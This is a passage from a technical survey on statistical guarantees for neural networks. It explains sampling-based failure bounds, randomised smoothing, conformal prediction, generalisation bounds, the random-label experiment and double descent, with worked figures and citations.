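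For language models, the right unit to sample also depends on the claim. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from the model Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt, and found that they disagreed for about 7.5% of prompts, so one answer is an unreliable test of whether a particular prompt is safe. However, one answer to each of 10,000 independently drawn prompts gives a valid bound on the overall failure rate. Taking 20 answers to each of 500 prompts also produces 10,000 answers, but they cover only 500 independent prompts.

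Developers must also choose the network before they see the test results. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two labels, there is a 62% chance that at least one labels all ten test images correctly, and a developer who picks that one will badly overestimate its accuracy. If developers fix k candidates in advance and test them all on the same images, they can correct for this by multiplying the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by k. With 1,000 versions of the digit network and 10,000 images, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

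This correction no longer works if developers use the results to design the next version. They might, for example, retrain a network on the images it misclassified and repeat the test. A network that had merely memorised those images would pass, so the developers need new test data to bound its failure rate.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Even an attacker who draws queries at random can use a program to send thousands of them. If the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts is 95%. Most attackers also learn from their failed attempts, and Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts against attackers who adapt. A deliberate search can find failures that random tests miss, as it did for the digit network.

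## Probabilistic guarantees by randomised smoothing and conformal prediction

Random sampling can still give a guarantee against attackers if developers change what they deploy. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and small changes to the input provably can't alter the result. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. Like testing, both methods only require running the network.

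### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the certification algorithm estimates them:

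1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's probability, with a failure probability of 0.001.
4. If p is greater than ½, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With probability at least 0.999 over the noise, any radius R the algorithm returns is valid, meaning that g gives the same answer for every image less than a Euclidean distance R from x. Step 2 needs new copies because the winner's lead in the first vote may be partly due to chance.

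### Comparing two shifted Gaussians

Suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and those of x + δ form an identical cloud around x + δ. If δ is short, the two clouds overlap heavily, so if f returns the candidate on nearly all of the first cloud, it must also return it on at least half of the second.

The exact limit comes from the worst possible f, which returns the candidate with probability p on the first cloud and as rarely as possible on the second. It does this by returning the candidate where the second cloud is least dense relative to the first. At a point z, the ratio of the second density to the first is proportional to exp(δ·(z − x)/σ²), which grows in the direction of δ and is constant perpendicular to it. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with the candidate on the side containing x and another class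 on the other side.

Only the position along δ now matters, so the problem has one dimension. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x for the first cloud to give the candidate with probability p. The second cloud's centre is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the candidate's probability there is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), and a class with more than half the probability wins the vote. The proof depends on f only through p, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p and its answer changes just beyond R.

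### The radius after 100,000 samples

If f returns the candidate on all 100,000 copies, the lower bound is p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, by the same calculation as for a series of tests without a failure. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ, the largest possible with this many samples. The maximum radius grows slowly with the number of samples, from 3.2σ with 10,000 agreeing copies to about 4.4σ with a million. Certifying a much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

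The digit network made no errors under noise with σ = 0.1. If that held for 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the smoothed network would have a certified radius of 0.38 around that image. The adversarial changes described earlier were about four times as long (0.058 × 28, or about 1.6). Certifying changes of that length would require σ to be at least 0.43, and the network would still have to give every noisy copy the same label.

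The certificate applies only to g. The original network may still have adversarial examples very close to x, in regions that the noise rarely reaches, so developers who want the guarantee must deploy the vote instead. A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies than a certificate, and Cohen and colleagues classified photographs in 0.15 seconds each with 100 copies. Their prediction algorithm abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with changes slightly smaller than R.

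### Certified accuracy on photographs

Most recent work reports results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network usually used to generate images, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to do both jobs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the diffusion model but retrains the classifier on images where the diffusion model removed the noise especially badly.

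The table gives the share of test images that each smoothed classifier labelled correctly with at least the stated certified radius. Brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 covers turning one value from black to white, or changing 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

| Method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
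| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but with only 100 images the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so its lead at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. The figures also depend on the underlying classifier. When Lei and colleagues repeated Carlini's method with a less accurate classifier, they certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

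Certifying larger radii also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Without smoothing, Carlini's classifier labelled 88.6% of these images correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.8% with the amount of noise that worked best at radius 0.5, and to 60.0% with the amount that worked best at radius 2.

Certification is slow because the network must run thousands of times for each image. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per photograph. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 photographs at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one GPU. On newer hardware, Lei's fastest model took 6 seconds per photograph, while a method that denoises each copy in several steps and repeats the vote took 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating the effect of the noise using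 a locally linear approximation of the network.

### Limits in high dimension

A 224 × 224 colour photograph has d = 150,528 values. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194 (σ√d), while 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.9. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the gap between these distances grows with the dimension.

It is less clear that the radius itself must shrink. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that it does, citing an upper bound that contains the factor 5/√d. For Gaussian noise, however, the bound's other factor is roughly the length of the noise, σ√d, so the dimension cancels and the bound is about 5σ. The bound then depends on how much noise a classifier can tolerate, which Cohen and colleagues argue increases with resolution.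 Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so a 224 × 224 photograph can tolerate about four times as much noise per pixel as a 56 × 56 one. Enlarging the small photograph also makes any change to it four times as long, so the certificate covers about the same visible changes at both resolutions.

The limit is more serious if the attacker may change every pixel slightly. A Euclidean radius of R guarantees robustness only to changes of up to R/√d in every value at once. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that the guarantee shrinks with d in the same way for many other common noise distributions. For the photograph, a radius of 1 covers changes of only 1/388 per value, about two thirds of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Even a radius of 3.8, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify with σ = 1, covers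 only about two and a half steps. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) suggests that certificates could improve by using more information about the classifier than just the probability of the winning class.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction addresses ordinary errors instead of attacks. It needs a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the label. For the digit network, a developer who wants 90% coverage could proceed as follows:

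1. Collect 99 labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the score of the correct label for each image, and let q be the 90th smallest of these scores.
3. For a new image, return the set of all digits whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every digit to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the network assigns 0.98 to "seven" for an image, the set is {7}, and if it assigns 0.55 to "four" and 0.40 to "nine", the set is {4, 9}.

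The proof that the set contains the correct digit with probability at least 90% requires the 99 calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution always meet this condition. Since the network was fixed beforehand, the 100 scores of the correct labels are exchangeable too. Without ties, the new image's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. This score is at most q exactly when at most 89 of the calibration scores are below it, which means that its rank is at most 90. The probability of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

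This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. A network that assigned probabilities at random would also reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about nine of the ten digits on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same method for predicting numerical quantities, with the prediction error as the score, which gives an interval around each prediction.

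The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. With a particular set of 99 images, the long-run coverage might be 87% or 93%, since its standard deviation across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3 points.

### Coverage for each group

The guarantee is marginal, which means that it holds on average over all inputs. Conditional coverage would require at least 90% for each individual input. Suppose one image in ten comes from an old scanner, and the sets contain the correct digit for only half of these images but for 94.4% of the others. Overall coverage is then

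0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% = 90%,

so the guarantee holds although anyone using the old scanner gets a wrong set half of the time. Barber and colleagues give a medical example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

If developers know the groups in advance, they can calibrate separately for each. With 99 calibration images from each scanner, the proof applies to each scanner separately. But developers may not know which groups matter, and each group needs enough examples. With only eight images from a scanner, even setting the threshold at the largest calibration score guarantees only 8/9 coverage, so a 90% guarantee would require returning all ten digits every time.

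No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman showed that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees it for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. This is because a sample almost never contains the same input twice, so the data can't rule out that labels behave differently at exactly the input in question.

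Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require coverage only for groups that make up at least a fraction δ of the population. With δ = 0.1, running the ordinary method at 99% guarantees 90% coverage in every such group, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of it. The resulting intervals may be very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every distribution can make them substantially shorter on average.

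The theorem requires coverage for every possible group of that size, including groups that nobody would consider meaningful. For exchangeable data, restricting the groups to inputs within some distance of a point, such as patients similar to a given one, doesn't remove the barrier if the inputs have more than twice as many dimensions as there are examples. Barber and colleagues show that useful intervals are possible with simpler groups and enough data. Researchers can also assume that the distribution changes smoothly with the input, but this usually gives only an asymptotic guarantee of conditional coverage.

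### Language models and distribution shift

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction returns a set of options that contains the correct one with the chosen probability, as it does for digits. Free text has too many possible answers to list, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) splits an answer into separate claims, assigns each a confidence and deletes those below a threshold. The score of a calibration question is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from its answer. If the threshold for new questions is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, then with probability at least 90% over the random choice of calibration and new questions, the remaining text contains no false claim.

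An empty answer satisfies this guarantee, so researchers must separately measure how much useful text is left. People or programs must also decide which calibration claims are false, and the guarantee depends on those judgements being correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on long answers with a target of 80%, which would allow one answer in five to contain a false claim.

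These guarantees can fail if the mix of questions changes. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the sets contain the correct option for 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones. Coverage is then 90% overall. If users ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, coverage falls to 70%, although the model does as well as before on each kind.

A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it by giving each hard calibration question nine times the weight of an easy one when choosing the threshold. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates such weights from how similar the calibration prompts are to the new ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, its coverage under distribution shift was consistently better than the standard method's. It also gives coverage bounds for finite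 samples. But weighting can't make up for kinds of question missing from the calibration data, and the developer has to recalibrate after changing the model.

### Cheaper certificates and attackers

Conformal prediction can also reduce the computation that randomised smoothing needs. Park and colleagues train a second, surrogate network to predict the winning class's probability from a single run. They compare its predictions with the lower bounds from sampling on a calibration set, and subtract an allowance large enough to correct most overestimates. The certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and after about 100,000 images the surrogate saves more computation than preparing its training data required.

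However, the guarantee is weaker. Sampling keeps the failure probability small for each image, but the surrogate keeps it small only on average over images, so it could overestimate the radius for the same group every time. An attacker's images are also not exchangeable with the calibration images. The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer. The theorem shows that the surrogate probably agrees with the smoothed classifier at x, but not that the surrogate's answer would stay the same after an attacker had changed x.

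In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) address the problem that attacks break exchangeability. They add noise to each input and use the comparison of shifted Gaussians to extend a bound calibrated on unaltered images to every image the attacker can produce. They claim that, on average over calibration sets and future inputs, an attacker can change the answer and still have it approved for at most a fraction α of inputs.

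On ImageNet, with α = 5% and a small radius of 0.14, the version of the method that needs the fewest runs approved 56.1% of images after one run each, plus 50 runs for the vote that chose the label. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% with 2,000 runs. The 5% refers to all inputs, including those the method rejects. If it approves 56% of them, an attacker could have changed almost 9% of the approved answers.

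## Textbook generalisation bounds and the random-label experiment

Testing and conformal prediction both need labelled examples that were not used in training. A generalisation bound instead uses a network's error on the training data to put an upper limit on its true error. The textbook bounds depend on how varied the functions that training could have produced are. They are useful for small models but vacuous for large networks, and a 2016 experiment showed that sharper calculations of the same kind could not fix this.

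### A bound for every network at once

Developers multiply the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by k to allow for picking the best of k fixed networks. Training also picks a network by its results on a set of examples, but the candidates are all possible settings of the parameters. The simplest generalisation bound makes the same correction, with k equal to the number of possible settings.

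Suppose K bits are enough to name any network in the class, so that the class has at most 2ᴷ members. Let R̂(f) be the fraction of the n training examples that f misclassifies. For one network fixed before anyone draws the data, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The probability that some network in the class has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most 2ᴷ exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

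R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This includes the network that training picks, whatever the training method. For a class of a million networks (20 bits), 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points.

A network with 1.6 million 32-bit parameters has K = 51.2 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 19, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require about 1.8 billion examples or, with 50,000 examples, a network of at most about 45 parameters.

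The bound depends on the number of networks in the class, regardless of what they compute. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a small class of complicated functions gets the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

### VC dimension

Counting parameter settings overstates the variety in a class, because many settings give the same answers on the data. In Agarwal's example, each system switches its output from 0 to 1 at a threshold θ. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only n + 1 different labellings of n distinct points.

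*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can assign the labels 0 and 1 to them in every combination. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers the label 1 and the larger the label 0. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. They can separate three corners of a square in every way, but they can't put two diagonally opposite corners on one side and the remaining two on the other.

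The number of parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the functions sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension when their sign is used to label inputs. A large enough α can make the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of suitably chosen points.

For a class with VC dimension v, the gap is at most a constant times √((v + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ and for every distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that, for problems with two labels, a class has uniform convergence over all distributions only if its VC dimension is finite. A large dimension is a problem because, if a class shatters 2n inputs and the distribution draws only from those, a sample of n examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and the class contains functions that fit the sample perfectly and get every unseen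 input wrong.

For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is at most a constant times WL log W. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L), so the upper bound can't be much lower in general. For a network with 1.6 million parameters and ten layers, WL log₂ W is about 330 million, while the training set has 50,000 examples.

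Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one layer of ReLUs and only 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for any n distinct inputs with d entries each. The network first computes a weighted sum that is different for every input, which orders the inputs along a line. Each ReLU switches on just before one of them. The lowest input activates only one ReLU, whose output weight can be set to give the desired answer. The next input activates that ReLU and one more, whose weight can correct the total, and so on up the line. For 50,000 colour images of 28 × 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights.

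### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension covers the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can fit random labels on the inputs that the developers actually have:

E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Here f(xᵢ) is +1 or −1, each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, and E is the average over the tosses. A class containing one function has complexity 0. If a class contains a function and its opposite, one of the two usually matches slightly more than half of the tosses, so the complexity is about 0.004 for 50,000 inputs. A class that can fit every labelling of the inputs has complexity 1.

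With high probability, the gap between training error and error on new data is at most the Rademacher complexity plus a small term for sampling error. A complexity of 0.004 therefore gives a useful bound, but a complexity of 1 does not. Nobody can calculate exactly the best fit a large network could achieve to random labels, but one can assign labels by coin toss, train the network on them and measure how well it fits.

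### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues did essentially this, though with ten labels instead of two. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and replaced each label with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained several networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks included small versions of two well-known image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, and plain networks with one or three layers of 512 units. The table gives their accuracy without explicit regularisation, the techniques developers add to prevent overfitting.

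| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random labels, test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, even though its settings had not been tuned for them.

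The networks also fitted the training data perfectly when the researchers shuffled each image's pixels in a different random order or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. These images were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because random images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks were learning from the correct labels while memorising the false ones.

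Training a network on purely random labels does more than make it memorise them. The follow-up study *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that this training can help the network learn a later task from new images, but can hinder that learning under some conditions.

### Turning regularisation off

Textbooks suggest handling a very large class of networks by trading fit for simplicity. Developers can rank subclasses by capacity and choose the network with the lowest sum of training error and the bound for its subclass. In practice, they use regularisers that are supposed to have a similar effect. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

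Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques help but can't be the main reason networks generalise. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05% with random crops and weight decay, and 85.75% without either. With no regularisation, Inception scored 33 percentage points higher than the three-layer network. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers reduced accuracy substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

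Regularisation didn't reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. But AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so the effect of regularisation depends on the architecture.

### What the experiment rules out

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the images, the number of examples and the training settings must have the same value for true and random labels, because these were the same in both cases. Inception's gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least about 0.9, even for the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points. Better mathematics cannot make such a bound informative about the network trained on true labels.

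This argument applies to VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's losses in the worst case, whatever the labels are. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that it undermines a natural defence of the textbook account, that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class, because that part is evidently large enough to fit random labels.

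The experiment is consistent with the theorems, which state that low capacity is enough for a small gap under every distribution. They don't imply that a high-capacity network must generalise badly on photographs. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes what is necessary to learn under all distributions from what explains one algorithm's success on one distribution. A bound can also use information that differs between the two experiments, such as the labels, the trained weights or the path training took.

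The puzzle was not entirely new. In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues had reported that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed to fit the training data, part of a pattern later called double descent. But the random-label experiment was easy to understand and repeat, which made the problem hard to ignore. Litman and Guo (2026) still cite it in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* when they call the classical capacity bounds vacuous at practical scale.

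### The size of the weights

Much earlier, in 1998, Peter Bartlett had already argued against counting parameters in a paper whose subtitle states that the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network. His bound for networks with sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum into a smoothly increasing but limited output, depends on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit and not on the number of units.

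This helps because, in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, adding inputs doesn't make a unit more sensitive to small changes as long as the weights shrink to match.

Zhang and colleagues note that Bartlett's bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, and that later versions with other measures of weight size didn't seem to explain their results. Researchers developed many new bounds of this type after 2016. A common form takes the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, multiplies it by a measure of how far training moved the weights from their starting values, and divides by the margin and by √n. The margin is the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest.

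Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples n grew, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds rose because the product of the layers' stretching factors grew roughly in proportion to n, which outweighed the division by √n.

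These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Still, even the VC bound, though large, shrinks as the training set grows. A bound that grows with the training set while the error falls can't be measuring what makes the network generalise.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault. After 2016, researchers had hoped to get useful bounds by restricting the class to networks that training could produce. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a learning problem where even this restriction doesn't help.

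Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is independent of the label and consists of D independent Gaussian values with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each of the n training examples. Its weights are then 2nu for the signal part and Σ yᵢzᵢ for the noise part.

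On a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The noise adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 1 when D = 1,000n. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000.

The noise weights include each training example's own noise, which adds about 32y to that example's output, for a total of about 36y. If we reverse the sign of z in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier misclassifies every altered example.

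Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered data set S′ is just as likely to be drawn as the original S. A uniform convergence bound may exclude data sets with a total probability of δ, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most a quarter, there is at least one pair S and S′ in which neither is excluded. The classifier trained on S has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on S′, so the bound must be close to 1. This holds even though the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds, all of which have low true error.

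Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect experimentally in a ReLU network with 100,000 units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. Random test points rarely land in these irregularities, much as adding random noise to an input rarely produces an adversarial example.

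### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

The result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can differ from true error in either direction. In the example, the error on S′ is much higher than the true error, so it would not lead anyone to trust a bad classifier. A one-sided bound would only have to rule out an error much lower than the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but argue that existing techniques are in effect two-sided, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to random mixtures of networks. They also allow that uniform convergence might still work with explicit regularisation, a caveat that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats.

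Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, show that a one-sided bound always exists when an algorithm is known to succeed, since one can take the class of its good outputs. That explanation would be circular, so they look for a bound that doesn't assume success. They study linear regression with a few useful features, a practically unlimited number of junk features and label noise of variance σ². The solution with the smallest weights that fits the data exactly has a squared error that approaches σ², the lowest possible, as the amount of data grows. But every two-sided bound on the algorithm's typical outputs remains at least 3σ², and the worst gap between training and test error, over all linear predictors with weights no larger than that solution's, grows without limit.

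They then require the bound to hold only for solutions that fit the sample exactly. This removes the harmful pairs, because a solution trained on S doesn't fit S′, and the resulting bound does approach σ². Small weights and an exact fit together guarantee a small error here, though neither does alone. The guarantee is asymptotic and applies to a problem designed to be easy to analyse.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) instead bounds the error of a surrogate, a slightly different classifier for which uniform convergence works, and adds the difference between the two classifiers' errors. In one example, the inputs are strings of bits, labelled by whether more than half of the bits are 1. The original classifier errs only on inputs that reverse every bit of a training example. With 100 bits and 50,000 examples, such an input almost never occurs, but a training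 set made up of all the reversed examples is as probable as the original, so uniform convergence fails for this classifier as before.

The surrogate discards the first 30 bits of each training example and fills them in at random whenever it classifies an input, so it almost never recognises an opposite. The paper's formula bounds the original classifier's expected generalisation gap at less than 0.1 percentage points. But the method requires a suitable surrogate, and the paper provides one only for this puzzle and for linear regression.

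*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) explains why such extra knowledge may be needed. It proves that any bound of a commonly used type must sometimes be very loose for the smallest-weight solution in linear regression. It concludes that a useful measure of complexity has to depend on the distribution of the data, a dependence the textbook bounds were designed to avoid.

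## Why fitting the training data exactly need not hurt

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any errors in the labels. Experiments and exactly solvable examples show that it doesn't always harm predictions on new data. The harm depends on which exact fit training selects and on whether the data allow that fit to spread label noise thinly. The textbook advice against interpolation is therefore not true in general, and a vacuous bound isn't evidence that a large network will do badly either.

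### The bias-variance trade-off

Suppose we measure ten points on a smooth curve, with some noise, and want to predict the curve elsewhere. The average squared error of a prediction, over many possible training sets, has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true value. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one training set to another, and noise is randomness in the measurements that no model can predict. A straight line misses the bends in the curve, so it has high bias, but it changes little with new measurements. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points, but it also fits the noise and can swing wildly between the points.

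According to the textbook rule, bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the best model lies at its lowest point. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

The equation above always holds, but the U-shaped curve is a claim about how its terms change. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error can fall while variance is still rising, if bias falls faster. Researchers therefore have to measure bias and variance separately.

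### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve of test error to much larger models. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits. The first layer's random weights were fixed, which gave the network N random features, and training adjusted only the weights on those features. As N grew, the test error first followed the U, then peaked at N = 10,000, where the network had just enough features to fit the data exactly and was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and went below the bottom of the U. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

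They found a similar curve when they trained both layers on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, which is roughly what a network needs to match ten output values for each of 4,000 images. Small networks were hard to train reliably, so they started each one from the weights of the next smaller network. Without this step the curve was noisier, but the peak was still visible.

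Belkin and colleagues called the pattern double descent, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces related results back to 1989.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in more modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a common image classifier, and trained each version on CIFAR-10. When they replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, the test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training data. With the original labels, the test error only plateaued. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared even without added label noise. Label noise and data augmentation, which both make the training set harder to fit, moved the peak towards larger networks.

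Training time had a similar effect. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose around the time the network began to fit the training set, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error on average. They conjecture that making a model more complex can increase test error only when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. The conjecture is hard to test precisely because they don't define "close" and chose the cut-off for "nearly zero" by rule of thumb.

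Adding training data can move the peak in test error towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up at it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in transformers trained to translate German into English, some of which did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

Developers may rarely encounter the peak in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is not expected when developers stop training early, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it.

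### An exact calculation for least squares

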